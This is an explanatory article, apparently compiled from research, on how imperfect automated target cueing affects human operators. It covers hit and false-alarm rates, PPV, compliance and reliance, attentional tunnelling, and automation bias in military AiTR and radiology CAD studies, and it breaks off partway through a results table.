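# Imperfect Automated Target Cueing and How Well Operators Detect Targets

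## What is automated target cueing, and how are its errors measured?

Automated target cueing uses software to search a scene or sensor image for likely targets and mark where they are. A person then makes the decision about each one. The mark, or cue, can be a box around a vehicle in a video feed, an arrow at the edge of a helmet display, a sound or a vibration. The best-known uses are military, but similar software is also used where people have more imagery than they can search well. Radiologists read scans with software that marks suspicious areas, and rescue teams can fly drones that flag possible survivors.

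These aids mistakenly mark bushes and parked tractors, and they miss real targets. For about four decades, psychologists and engineers have run experiments on how such mistakes affect which targets operators find, which marks they check again, and what they fail to notice. Readers need some vocabulary to understand these experiments, because "95% accurate" can describe a very good aid or a nearly useless one.

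### From sensor image to mark

Most cueing aids for imagery use a detection algorithm, now usually a neural network, to score each candidate region of a camera or thermal image by how much it resembles a target. The software marks a region on the display only if its score is above a threshold, which is the amount of evidence required for an alert. If no region scores above the threshold, the operator sees the same image as without the aid.

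Aided target recognition, or AiTR, is the US Army's name for systems that detect, label or highlight possible targets for a soldier. Such a system can leave the soldier to identify the target and decide whether to shoot, as in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), an experiment by the Army's Soldier Center and its partners. Forty active-duty soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets and guarded an entry point while a figure in camouflage walked towards them through a crowd of civilians. A simulated aid put a yellow box or a soft yellow glow around the figure. It did not show whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, so the soldiers had to work that out from the camouflage pattern and then shoot or let the figure pass.

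The Army's current work puts AiTR on small drones. The C5ISR Center, the Army's laboratory for sensors and communications, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, have been developing the technology since 2019. According to Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, soldiers with the drones then in service searched large areas of terrain by watching the video feed for long periods. The new system does the searching for them. In a trial at Fort Irwin, California, the drone launched, flew to the area of interest, searched it and passed back the targets it detected without further human input. The detections go to the Android Tactical Assault Kit, a map application the Army already uses. Sergeant Brian Ward, a squad leader who took part, called the system a game changer, "especially if you can choose which one to nominate and call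 for engagement."

Ward's remark fairly describes the division of labour, in which the software finds targets and the soldier nominates them, but it leaves open who looks for the targets the software misses. A soldier watching the feed may see them, but the system is largely meant to let the soldier stop watching, and then nobody sees the missed targets.

Lafontaine writes for the Army's public affairs office, and the article contains no error rates. According to the programme's lead, Mathew Wilson, the Army had not yet fielded AiTR in August 2025. *C5ISR Center research enables Soldiers to 'see' farther through advanced UAS optics* (Lafontaine, March 2026) describes the next step, a light, cheap telescope for small drones that the engineers intend to couple with AiTR algorithms "for rapid search and cueing". The Army planned to demonstrate the first prototypes in the field later in 2026.

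### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

Suppose a drone brings back imagery that software divides into 1,010 tiles, 10 of which contain a target. (These numbers are invented but plausible.) The aid has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Researchers describe its results using signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence. Under this method, each tile has one of four outcomes.

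| | Target in the tile | No target in the tile |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid marks the tile** | 9 hits | 50 false alarms |
| **Aid is silent** | 1 miss | 950 correct rejections |

All the usual measures of an aid come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |
| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections) | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% |
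| Reliability | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all cases | 959 ÷ 1,010 = 95% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 9 ÷ 59 = 15% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses) | 950 ÷ 951 = 99.9% |

The aid is therefore right on about 95% of tiles, but only 9 of its 59 alerts are real. An operator who has heard "95%" and then finds that five out of six alerts are false will reasonably conclude that something is broken, even though both figures are correct. An aid that never gave an alert would have a higher reliability, 99%, because it would be right on all 1,000 empty tiles and wrong only on the 10 with targets.

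The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of cases in which a target is present. Here it is about 1%. Write h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate, and Bayes' theorem gives

PPV = (h × b) ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b)).

When b is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because even five per cent of a thousand empty tiles is 50 tiles.

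*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, gives the example of an aid with 32 hits, 8 misses, 24 false alarms and 36 correct rejections in 100 cases. Its hit rate is 80%, its false alarm rate is 40%, and its reliability is 68%. It is a far worse detector than the aid in the tile example, but 57% of its alerts are real, compared with 15% for the tile aid, because 40 of Schuler's 100 cases contain a signal. On those same 100 cases, the tile aid's PPV would be 92%.

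This matters for nearly every experiment on cueing. Schuler notes that real hazards tend to be rare and that experimenters make them more frequent in the laboratory. A participant who meets one target an hour supplies very little data. The hit rate and the false alarm rate depend on the detector and its threshold, so in principle they carry over from the laboratory to the field, but the PPV does not because it also depends on how common targets are. With the same software and settings, an aid whose alerts were mostly true in an experiment may give mostly false ones over empty desert.

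Some experimenters build in a low PPV. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, each civilian had a one-in-three chance of carrying a yellow mark. About ten civilians were in view at a time, so the display showed three or four false marks along with the one true mark, which gives a PPV of roughly 23%.

An aid's reliability also doesn't show whether it tends to miss targets or raise false alarms. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave groups of students different aids for spotting failures on a gauge. One aid produced 40 hits, 32 false alarms, 8 correct rejections and no misses. Another produced 8 hits, 32 misses, 40 correct rejections and no false alarms. Both were right on 48 of 80 trials, or 60% reliable, but they would seem very different to an operator. With the false-alarm-prone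 aid, 56% of alerts were real and every silence was correct, while with the miss-prone aid, every alert was real and 56% of silences were correct. Whether one kind of error harms operators more than the other is among the most disputed questions in the field.

Imagery poses a further difficulty because the analyst chooses the size of a tile, whereas a gauge trial is a natural unit. If the analyst cuts the same pictures into 4,040 smaller tiles, with the same 10 targets and 59 marks, correct rejections rise from 950 to 3,980. Reliability rises from 95% to almost 99%, and the false alarm rate falls from 5% to just over 1%, although nothing on the operator's display has changed. The hit rate and the PPV do not change. Those two figures, along with the number of alerts per hour, are the useful ones for somebody who wants to know what working with an aid will be like.

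### Sensitivity and threshold

Engineers can sometimes build an aid that makes fewer errors of both kinds, but most of the time they can only choose which errors it makes.

Imagine plotting the algorithm's scores for all the empty tiles. They form something like a bell curve. The scores for tiles with targets form another bell curve, further to the right. If the curves did not overlap, a threshold in the gap would separate targets from non-targets perfectly. In practice they do overlap: some bushes look more like a tank than some tanks do, particularly tanks under netting. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. As Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out, one can calculate it from the two rates:

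d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the tile aid this comes to 1.282 − (−1.645), or about 2.93. A d′ of 0 is guessing, and Schuler puts near-perfect performance at about 5. Schuler's own example aid has a d′ of about 1.1.

The threshold is a vertical line through the two curves, and the aid marks every tile to the right of it. Moving the line to the left puts more of both the target curve and the empty-tile curve to its right, so the aid misses fewer targets but produces more false alarms. Moving it to the right does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires moving the curves apart, which takes a better sensor, a better algorithm or a closer look.

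The counts below are for the tile aid at four thresholds, with its sensitivity fixed at 2.93. They include fractions of a target because they are averages over many sets of 1,010 tiles.

| Threshold | Targets found (of 10) | Targets missed | False alarms | PPV | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 274 | 3% | 72.8% |
| As in the example | 9.0 | 1.0 | 50 | 15% | 95.0% |
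| High | 7.3 | 2.7 | 10 | 42% | 98.7% |
| Very high | 4.3 | 5.7 | 1 | 81% | 99.3% |

Lowering the threshold from the example's value to the very low one detects, on average, 0.9 more targets but produces 224 more false alarms. Reliability, shown in the last column, keeps rising as the threshold goes up, even though the aid with the highest reliability misses more than half of the targets.

Which setting is best? Meyer and Kuchar give the standard answer, which depends on the base rate and on what each error costs. Count correct outcomes as free, and the aid should give an alert when the evidence favours a target by more than

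((1 − b) ÷ b) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

to one. With 100 empty tiles for every target and equal costs, that is 100 to one, a very strict threshold. The threshold in the example corresponds to only about 1.7 to one. It makes sense if a miss is roughly sixty times as costly as a false alarm. For a squad walking towards a possible ambush that is easy to believe, and it is the reason why designers of safety and military systems so often accept a flood of false alarms. The calculation does assume, though, that a false alarm costs the same whether it is the first of the day or the fiftieth. If operators respond to the fiftieth differently, the sum comes out wrong.

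Dixon and colleagues observe that the system's designer typically chooses the threshold, but some recent systems let the operator choose it. In the search-and-rescue system of *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), the operator sets a low and a high confidence threshold for the drones, based on the terrain, the available intelligence and his or her own abilities. When a detection passes only the low threshold, the drone scans further around the object and sends the operator a temporary alert to check if there is time. If the scan raises confidence above the high threshold, the alert becomes a high-confidence one and the drone waits for the operator, who has to approve every suspected target. Otherwise, the drone drops the detection. This design partly avoids the trade-off because a second scan can add evidence, whereas a lower threshold would only add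 alerts, but the extra scanning takes flying time.

### Compliance, reliance and cross-checking

The operator also looks for targets, usually with some view of the raw image, and has a threshold for deciding that one is present. An aid's effect in use depends on how its alerts and silences move that threshold. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students do a visual detection task with a warning light that was sometimes wrong, and suggested from the results that trust in a warning might have two separate dimensions. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, built the distinction into a general analysis of warning systems, and most later researchers have adopted it. Compliance is acting on the aid's alert, and reliance is taking its silence to mean that no target is there.

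In the tile example, an operator who complies with every alert and does nothing else will treat 59 tiles as targets, 50 of them wrongly. An operator who relies on every silence will skip 951 tiles and miss one target. A sensible operator might well rely on every silence but refuse to comply with every alert. So PPV is the natural guide to how far to comply, and NPV to how far to rely.

Compliance and reliance can both be partial. Meyer and Kuchar calculate how an ideal operator would respond when person and aid each have a d′ of 1, targets are as common as non-targets, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Without the aid, the operator should say "target" whenever the visual evidence exceeds −0.69, on a scale where 0 lies midway between the target and non-target curves. The cutoff should drop to −1.32 after an alert, so that weaker evidence is enough, and rise to 0.31 when the aid is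 silent. On this account, compliance and reliance are shifts in how much evidence a person requires, and researchers can measure whether those shifts are too big or too small for the quality of the aid.

Operators can often cross-check the aid against the raw data before accepting or rejecting what it indicates, such as by zooming in on the video, pulling up a photograph, or sending someone to the spot. Cross-checking removes much of the uncertainty, but it takes time. At five seconds a tile, an operator could check all 59 alerts in about five minutes. Checking the 951 tiles without alerts would take 79 minutes and find only one target, so it would not be surprising if operators checked the alerts and skipped the other tiles.

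Cross-checking also makes compliance harder to measure. A participant who agrees with a correct alert may have followed it blindly or may have looked and seen the target, so counting agreements is a poor way to measure trust. Schuler counts blind compliance separately from cross-checking. A "compliance rate" should be interpreted carefully if the experimenter gave participants no means of checking or did not record whether they used it.

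In a single-task experiment, where the participant only searches or monitors, checking the raw data again takes only time. In an experiment with a concurrent task, the participant must also look away from that task to check. The gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues had a concurrent task. Thirty-two undergraduates at the University of Illinois used a joystick to keep up with a moving target while watching for failures on the gauge, which the experimenters had deliberately made hard to read. A synthetic voice said "one" when the aid diagnosed a failure. The instructions gave both tasks equal priority.

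That set-up let Dixon and colleagues measure reliance without asking participants about trust. They recorded tracking error in the seconds before any failure or alert. Participants who take the lack of an alert to mean that all is well keep their eyes on the joystick task, while those who doubt it keep glancing down at the gauge, which makes their tracking worse. The same reasoning applies to any operator with two things to look at, although watching a gauge is very different from searching terrain.

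A concurrent task also changes what it means for an aid to help. With a single task, an aid helps if people detect more targets with it than without it. With a concurrent task, detection may stay the same while the other task improves because the aid has freed some attention, or the other task may suffer because the operator keeps stopping to check false alarms. Anyone looking for the crossover point, the reliability at which operators do equally well with and without an aid, has to decide which of these results to count. Soldiers in the field almost always have other tasks, and Wilson's case for the Army's drones is that soldiers who no longer have to fly them by hand are free to fight.

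## Does a cue make operators miss the targets it does not mark?

An aid can leave a real target unmarked because the target scores below the threshold, or because the software doesn't look for that kind of target. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, gives the example of a car that cues its driver to pedestrians but not to potholes. Either way, the operator has to find the target without the aid's help, and a mark elsewhere in the scene may make the operator less likely to find it.

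Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling. Christopher Wickens, who worked on several of the experiments below, defined it in 2005 as giving one task or source of information attention for longer than is optimal, and so failing to notice something elsewhere. Ignoring the rest of a scene may be sensible if it is nearly always empty, and in that case it would not count as tunnelling.

Cues probably make operators miss unmarked targets, but the best-known evidence comes from an experiment with an awkward design, and a recent attempt to replicate the effect produced only weak evidence of it.

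### How a cue shortens a search

Cues work because looking is slow. In a difficult search, people inspect objects more or less one at a time and stop when they find the target. If a scene holds N objects, each takes a time t to inspect, and responding takes a further time a, then the average search lasts

a + t × N ÷ 2,

since the target turns up, on average, about halfway through. A perfect cue cuts this to a + t because the operator has only one object to inspect. The model dates from the 1960s and leaves out a good deal (a red object among green ones hardly needs a search), but Warden considers it a reasonable approximation.

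Someone searching 37 objects unaided looks at about 18 of them before finding the right one, and may come across something else that matters on the way. A cue makes this less likely, because someone who goes straight to the marked object looks only at that one.

Real operators fall somewhere in between. In Warden's first experiment, 47 students looked for a particular object, such as a log or a piece of metal, in photographs of open country on a very wide monitor. Without a cue, the average search took 3.9 seconds with 12 objects in the scene and 6.3 seconds with 37, or roughly 95 milliseconds for each extra object. With a cue, the averages were 2.8 and 3.6 seconds, or about 31 milliseconds for each extra object. If participants had gone straight to the mark every time, the extra objects would have added no time, so they were still looking around a little. Warden suggests that some of this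 looking was for bombs, which participants had been told might occasionally appear.

### A nuclear device beside a tank

Much of the worry about tunnelling goes back to *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory that became the first half of a 1999 journal article. The 16 participants were eight civilian students and staff at the University of Illinois and eight Army personnel, most of whom worked with the university's officer training corps.

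Each participant sat in the middle of a room about ten feet square, with pictures of hilly terrain on three walls, and wore glasses that simulated a see-through helmet display. The participants played scouts who had to find a camouflaged target, say whether it was friend or foe, and give its compass bearing. While searching, they watched a bar on the display and pressed a button from time to time to jam the enemy's radar.

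In half the trials with an ordinary target, an arrow on the display pointed towards it. When the target came into view, the arrow turned into a reticle, a small lock-on frame. The aid never marked a wrong object. Whether a target got a cue depended on what kind of object it was.

| Target | Trials in each block of 20 | Marked by the aid? |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 6 | Always |
| Soldier | 6 | Never |
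| Land mine | 6 | Half the time |
| Nuclear device, beside a tank or a soldier | 2 | Never |

Yeh and colleagues did not cue the nuclear device, but they took other steps to help participants detect it. They drew it at a higher contrast than the other targets and put it within 15 degrees of the tank or soldier, so that it was likely to come into a participant's view. They also told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else.

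Participants found marked mines much faster than unmarked ones, with no reliable difference in accuracy, and they found about 98% of the expected targets. But they reported the nuclear device on only 53% of the trials in which it stood beside a marked tank, compared with 72% when it stood beside an unmarked soldier. Military and civilian participants showed the same pattern, though with eight people in each group, only a large difference between them would have been detectable.

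At least four things could explain that gap of 19 percentage points. Participants may have stopped searching once they had one target to report, or they may not have expected a second. The display's symbols may have hidden part of the terrain, or the mark may have captured participants' attention so that they missed a device in plain view. These explanations call for different remedies, but the experiment alone cannot distinguish between them.

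### Stopping after the first find

Tanks and soldiers look different, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared how easy the two were to find without a cue. If tanks were simply easier to spot, participants would have reported them sooner and overlooked more nuclear devices even with no arrow on the display. Mines appeared both with and without a cue, so they would have made a fair comparison, but the nuclear device never appeared alongside a mine.

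A bigger problem is that each trial ended after the participant reported one target, so anyone who reported the tank had no further chance to find the device.

Suppose that each target in such a trial has a constant chance per second of catching the participant's eye, and that the participant reports whichever target does so first. If participants report the device rather than a soldier in 72% of trials, the device catches the eye 72 ÷ 28, or about 2.6, times as fast as the soldier. If they report it rather than a tank in 53% of trials, it catches the eye only 53 ÷ 47, or about 1.1, times as fast as the tank. The whole gap would therefore appear if participants found marked tanks 2.3 times as fast as unmarked soldiers, with no change in how readily they noticed the device.

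The response times fit this account fairly well. When participants reported the device, they did so sooner beside a marked tank than beside a soldier. A race would produce this difference because participants find a marked tank quickly, so they report the device only if they find it even sooner. Yeh and colleagues offer another explanation, that they had placed the device where participants would pass it on their way to the tank.

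The race does not excuse the participants, because their instructions gave the device priority and a careful scout would have looked around before reporting a tank. Yeh and colleagues think that the cue strengthened participants' expectation of where the target was and so kept them from examining the rest of the terrain. They may well be right, but deciding to stop searching is different from failing to see a target, and an operator whose screen stays on after the first report can look again.

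Warden's experiment comes closer to that situation. The students searched for their log or piece of metal, and on one trial in six the scene also contained a bomb or mine, which the aid never marked. The instructions again gave the explosive priority, but this time participants were to find the ordinary object as well, so reporting one object did not end the trial. Participants missed 47.7% of the explosives when the ordinary object had a cue and 43.5% when it had none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

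This is weak evidence of a failure to replicate, because each participant was shown an explosive in a scene without any cue only twice. The 43.5% miss rate therefore comes from 92 trials, with 40 misses, and could easily be off by ten points in either direction. The cue could have modestly increased misses without the study detecting it, although a gap of 19 points would probably have shown up.

The two experiments differ in other ways besides the stopping rule. Warden's figures combine cues that were always right with cues that were wrong one time in six, and there is reason to think that unreliable cues cause less tunnelling. Warden's participants could see the whole monitor at once, while those in the virtual-reality room had to turn their heads. Warden's participants could also still stop early by pressing the key for the next trial. Warden ran two further experiments, one with an augmented-reality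 headset and one in virtual reality, and describes the evidence for tunnelling across all three as a trend.

### Rare targets are easy to miss anyway

When no cue was visible, Warden's participants missed over 40% of the explosives but only 15% of the ordinary objects. Similarly, in the experiment by Yeh and colleagues, participants failed to report 28% of the nuclear devices that appeared beside an unmarked soldier, but missed only about 2% of the targets they expected.

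Part of the reason is surely that the explosives and the nuclear device were rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched without an aid. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later work has traced this to people giving up sooner when targets are rare and demanding more evidence before they say that one is present.

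Rarity alone cannot explain the difference between the tank trials and the soldier trials, since the nuclear device was rare in both. But rarity does make it easy, in a study without an uncued comparison, to blame the cue for misses that would have happened anyway. In Warden's data, the miss rate was 28 percentage points higher for a rare uncued object than for an ordinary one, and adding a cue to the scene raised it by four points.

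Even the 28 points do not measure expectation alone, because participants studied a picture of the ordinary object for three seconds before each trial but had to remember what the five kinds of explosive looked like. The explosives may also have been harder to see.

A cue could make operators expect unmarked targets even less, because an operator who has learned that the arrow always leads to a target has less reason to think that anything else is out there. This overlaps with the explanation based on stopping early, since people stop searching when they expect to find nothing more. A second target on one trial in ten is much more frequent than most real surprises, so laboratory miss rates for rare targets may underestimate those in the field.

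### Symbols in front of the scene

A see-through display draws arrows, frames and scales over the terrain, and they can cover or camouflage what lies behind them. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, attribute the missed targets in Yeh and colleagues' experiments to this "overlay clutter". They note that researchers have seen the same problem with pilots' head-up displays.

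The second experiment in the 1999 article gives this idea some support. Participants got their cues either on the simulated helmet display or on a handheld display, which put nothing in front of the terrain. Cues again helped with expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, but the second effect was smaller with the handheld display. But a handheld display changes more than the clutter. Operators have to look down for the cue, then look up and work out where in the terrain it applies, and they are likely to see more of the terrain in the process.

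In the 1998 data, the kind of display also made some difference. For half of the participants, the symbols stayed fixed on the display wherever they looked. For the other half, the symbols shifted as the head moved to stay lined up with the world, with the heading scale along the real horizon and the reticle directly over the target. Participants with the aligned symbols reported more nuclear devices, but the difference was reliable only beside soldiers, where there was no cue, so it is little evidence about the effect of cues. Yeh and colleagues conclude that aligned symbols help people attend to the display and the terrain as one scene.

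Warden, Wickens and colleagues ran their own test with 25 people, who wore a headset and searched a real room for toy-block models. An arrow cut the average search time from 10.2 seconds to 4.9. A small map of the room, the most cluttered of the three cues, cut it to 6.7, and a simple picture of the target cut it only to 9.2. So knowing where to look helped more than having an uncluttered view. But there was no second, unmarked target to miss, so the test could not show whether clutter causes tunnelling.

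### Does the mark itself hold the eye?

The strongest version of the tunnelling idea is that a bright arrow or box captures attention whether or not the operator wants it to. Basic research gives this some support. In a 1980 experiment, Michael Posner cued people to the location of a target, and the cue was right 80% of the time. People did better when the cue was right and worse when it was wrong, because they then had to shift their attention back.

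Yeh's 2000 University of Illinois dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that participants detected more of the unexpected targets beside a marked object when the cues were only partly reliable. Yeh and Wickens published the same finding in 2001, from an experiment in which participants searched for targets during a simulated flight over terrain. If capture were the only cause of the misses, reliability should hardly matter, because an arrow that is often wrong is just as bright and covers just as much of the scene as one that is always right.

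This result is among the most informative in the literature on tunnelling because neither clutter nor simple capture predicts it. Reliability instead changes how much the operator trusts the aid. In Warden's interpretation, participants who trusted the cue less spread their attention more widely. They may also have searched for longer because they had to check whether the marked object was a target, which gave them more time to find the unmarked one. Under either explanation, tunnelling looks more like a search that stops too early than a failure of vision.

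A better aid may therefore make operators miss more of the targets it does not mark. The unreliable cues also hurt performance on the targets they were meant to mark, so this is not a reason to build worse aids. But it is worth testing a good aid with kinds of target it cannot mark, because a test without them would show the benefit of the cues but not the additional misses.

There are some hints that cues capture attention. One of Warden's cues was a line from the centre of the screen to the marked object, which helps guide the eye there. It was the fastest of the single cues, but participants missed about 11 percentage points more of the explosives with it than with no cue. The margin of error runs from one point fewer to 23 points more, so there may be no effect, though an 11-point effect would be large.

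Eye tracking could help show why participants missed the device. Someone who never looked at it stopped searching too soon or searched elsewhere, while someone who looked straight at it and still reported the tank failed to notice or recognise it. Yeh and colleagues tracked participants' heads but not their eyes, so they know that expected targets sometimes passed through a participant's field of view unreported, but not whether the participant looked at them.

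### When attention goes to another job

An aid can also lead operators to look away from the scene. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, summarise an experiment they published in 2007, in which participants worked as a tank gunner and a robot operator at the same time while also answering radio messages. In some conditions, a simulated AiTR system helped with the gunnery. Its cues were reliable and marked hostile targets but not neutral ones.

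With the aid, participants found more hostile targets and did better with the robot and the radio, but they detected fewer of the neutral targets. Chen and Terrence think the cues made it easier to switch between tasks. In their view, participants could attend to the robot until a cue prompted them to return to the gun, so they spent less time looking at the gunner's view.

Display clutter is unlikely to explain the misses here. The aid gave cues by vibration, which covers nothing on the screen, and where participants had visual cues too, 65% of them said afterwards that they had relied mainly on the vibrations. If Chen and Terrence are right, the cues also did not keep participants looking at one part of the scene. Participants also missed more neutral targets when they had to drive the robot by remote control, which again suggests that the misses depended on how much attention was left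 for the gunner's view.

Whether this counts as tunnelling depends on how much it mattered to notice the neutral targets. The participants were relying, in the sense introduced earlier, on the absence of a cue, which was reasonable for hostile targets. The extra attention improved their work on the other tasks. But a gunner who has not noticed which nearby people and vehicles are neutral knows less about what is around a target before firing.

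### Cancers outside the box

Radiology has a close parallel in computer-aided detection (CAD), which is software that puts boxes around suspicious areas of a scan. Kunar tested it with two groups of 20 students at the University of Warwick. The students had no medical background, but they practised until they could recognise the cancers. They then judged real mammograms, and Kunar had pasted an image of a cancerous mass into some of them.

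Each student saw 1,000 images in each condition, 100 of them with a mass. Of those 100, 60 had a box around the mass, 20 had a box somewhere else in the breast, and 20 had no box. Of the 900 healthy images, 225 also had a box. Only 60 of the 305 boxes were therefore correct, a PPV of about 20%. The NPV was 97%, because only 20 of the 695 images without a box contained a mass. Kunar told the students that boxes might be missing or in the wrong place.

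When the boxes appeared together with the image, the students in the second experiment missed only 6% of the masses inside a box. They missed 29% of masses overall, so they must have missed around 40% or more of those without a box. Kunar describes this as over-reliance on the aid.

The miss rate was highest in images with no box. This seems to count against capture, because if boxes caused misses by holding attention, the miss rate should be highest when a box is in the wrong place. The result fits better with students taking the absence of a box as a sign that the image was healthy, which was usually correct given the NPV.

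Kunar points out a flaw in this comparison, however. Students answered only "present" or "absent" and never had to show where the mass was. A student who mistook the contents of a misplaced box for a cancer would get credit for answering "present" even if they had not seen the actual mass. The true miss rate with a misplaced box must therefore be at least as high as the recorded one, and could be higher than the rate with no box.

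Kunar's students also never worked without the aid, so the experiments don't show how many masses they would have missed with no boxes. Without that rate, we can't tell whether the aid made them worse at finding unmarked masses. They missed far more masses outside the boxes than inside, but some of that gap comes from the help that a correct box gives, and masses that appear in one image out of ten are easy to miss in any case.

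Kunar mainly studied when to show the boxes. In another condition, students searched the image and answered before the boxes appeared, then answered again. Overall misses fell from 29% to 21%, with no significant change in false alarms. The improvement came from the images with a misplaced box. For masses inside a box, the miss rate rose from 6% to 11%, perhaps because a box shown later is easier to dismiss. If so, that is some evidence that a box shown from the start itself influences students' answers.

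Kunar suspects that students changed their answer to "present" because they saw a box and assumed they had overlooked something. The second answer took only about half a second, compared with a second and a quarter for the first, so students were hardly searching again. The box in these images was in the wrong place, so a radiologist who reasoned the same way would recall the right patient but look at the wrong part of the breast. The early search may also have let students find some masses that a misplaced box would have distracted them from.

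Letting the students choose whether to see the boxes did not work well either. In the first experiment they could ask for the boxes after giving an answer, and did so on only 34% of trials. They missed more masses than when the boxes appeared automatically (32% compared with 26%), although they made fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

Searching before the aid's marks appeared did not reliably affect how well people detected masses in images without any box, which are the closest equivalent to a target that the aid has missed. People may even search less thoroughly at first if they expect the marks. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues (2019), cited by Kunar, people who knew that the aid's marks would follow covered less of the image on their first search than people who had no aid.

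## Do operators accept a cue that marks the wrong object?

A wrong cue can draw attention away from a real target, and the operator may also mistake the marked object for the target. In two experiments at Colorado State University, people followed nearly four out of five wrong cues, although the instructions had warned them that the cues could be wrong. Professional airport screeners rejected most wrong alarms in a rather different task, but the wrong alarms still seem to have made them miss some knives.

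Researchers call it automation bias when an operator follows a wrong cue without checking it adequately. How much checking is adequate depends on how often the cue is right and how much time and effort a check takes, so an operator who accepts a wrong cue has not necessarily been careless.

### How a look-alike becomes a target

An operator who follows an arrow straight to the wrong truck has seen no other vehicles to compare it with. The arrow also changes what the operator expects. Suppose a scene contains 48 objects, one of them the target, and the cue is right five times out of six. Before anyone looks closely, the odds are 5 to 1 that a marked object is the target, and 47 to 1 against an object picked at random. Now suppose a glance gives 3 to 1 evidence against the object because one part seems to be the wrong colour. The operator should dismiss an unmarked object on that evidence.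 The odds still favour a marked object by 5 to 3, so accepting it is the better choice if accepting a wrong object is as bad as rejecting the target.

A longer look might strengthen the evidence against the cue to 20 to 1, enough to overturn it. But an operator who is already fairly sure the cue is right can reasonably accept it after a quick look, and so may not check long enough to catch a mistake.

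### An arrow, a map and a picture

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, measured how often people accept such look-alikes as the target. The 56 participants, all psychology students, sat in a room with 48 toy-block objects and wore a headset that drew symbols over their view of the room. Before each trial, they studied a picture of one object for five seconds. They then searched for it unaided or with one of the three cues from the group's 2022 test: the arrow, the small map of the room, or the picture, which stayed on the display.

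The cues were always right for half of the students. For the other 28, they were wrong on 17% of trials, or two in twelve with each kind of cue. On those trials, the object in the picture was not in the room, and the arrow or map marked a look-alike that differed in two features, such as a colour and a shape. The right answer was to select a blue block that meant "not present". These errors were false alarms rather than miscues because there was no real target elsewhere in the room. The students got no feedback on their answers.

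| Cue | Accuracy, cue right | Accuracy, cue wrong | Average time for wrong answers to a wrong cue | Average time for right answers to a wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 11 s | 41 s |
| Map | – | about the same as the arrow | 15 s | 38 s |
| Picture | 80% | 43% | 38 s | 52 s |

Across the three types of cue, the students followed 77% of the wrong cues. Without a cue, they found the right object on about 65% of trials. They were fastest and most accurate with a correct arrow, but when the arrow was wrong, they nearly always chose the wrong object.

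Warden and colleagues think the arrow is compelling because it appears to belong to the world and takes no effort to interpret. They cite an earlier experiment by Yeh's group, in which a helmet display helped soldiers more than a handheld one when its cue was right and misled them more when it was wrong. Their own map results do not fit this explanation well. The map stayed in one place on the display, and students had to work out where in the room its mark lay, yet they accepted its errors about as often as the arrow's. The arrow and the map both give a location and leave the student to compare the object there with a fading memory of the picture.

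The picture cue allowed a direct comparison, which probably explains much of its advantage. It was also never wrong in the way the arrow was, because on the "wrong" trials it still showed the correct object, although that object wasn't there. Even with an accurate picture in view and plenty of time, students gave the wrong answer on more than half of those trials.

Were they foolish to trust the arrow? A student who followed every arrow without looking would have been right on 83% of trials. The students in the experiment were right on about 76%, by the figures in the table, because they also went wrong on 11% of the trials with a correct arrow. Overriding an arrow was slow, too. To be sure that an object is absent, one has to look at everything in the room, and the few students who did this took about half a minute longer than those who accepted the look-alike. (The 41-second average rests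 on only about seven trials.)

This scoring treats choosing a look-alike as no worse than failing to find the target. For a soldier deciding what to shoot at, choosing a look-alike may be far worse. If so, the same readiness to accept the arrow would be a bad habit.

### The errors of a real detector

In that experiment, as in most research on cueing, the experimenters decided which object each wrong cue would mark. Human-computer interaction researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method. Its weakness is that real software may confuse objects that no person would, and its errors might be easier to catch.

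Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues (2024) therefore gave people cues from a working detector in *Beyond the Wizard of Oz*. Four of them had also worked on the 2023 experiment, which used much the same task. Raikwar's doctoral dissertation at Colorado State, *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience* (2024), describes the system. A camera on the front of the headset sent images to a small neural network, which the team had trained entirely on computer-generated images of the 40 target objects. The network ran throughout each search, so an arrow that started out wrong could jump to the right object when the wearer turned towards it. All 40 objects were always in the room, so the errors were true miscues.

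Of the 53 participants, most of them students, 25 used the detector and 28 had an arrow that was always correct. Everyone also searched for the same 40 objects without a cue.

| Group | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | Time without cue | Time with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
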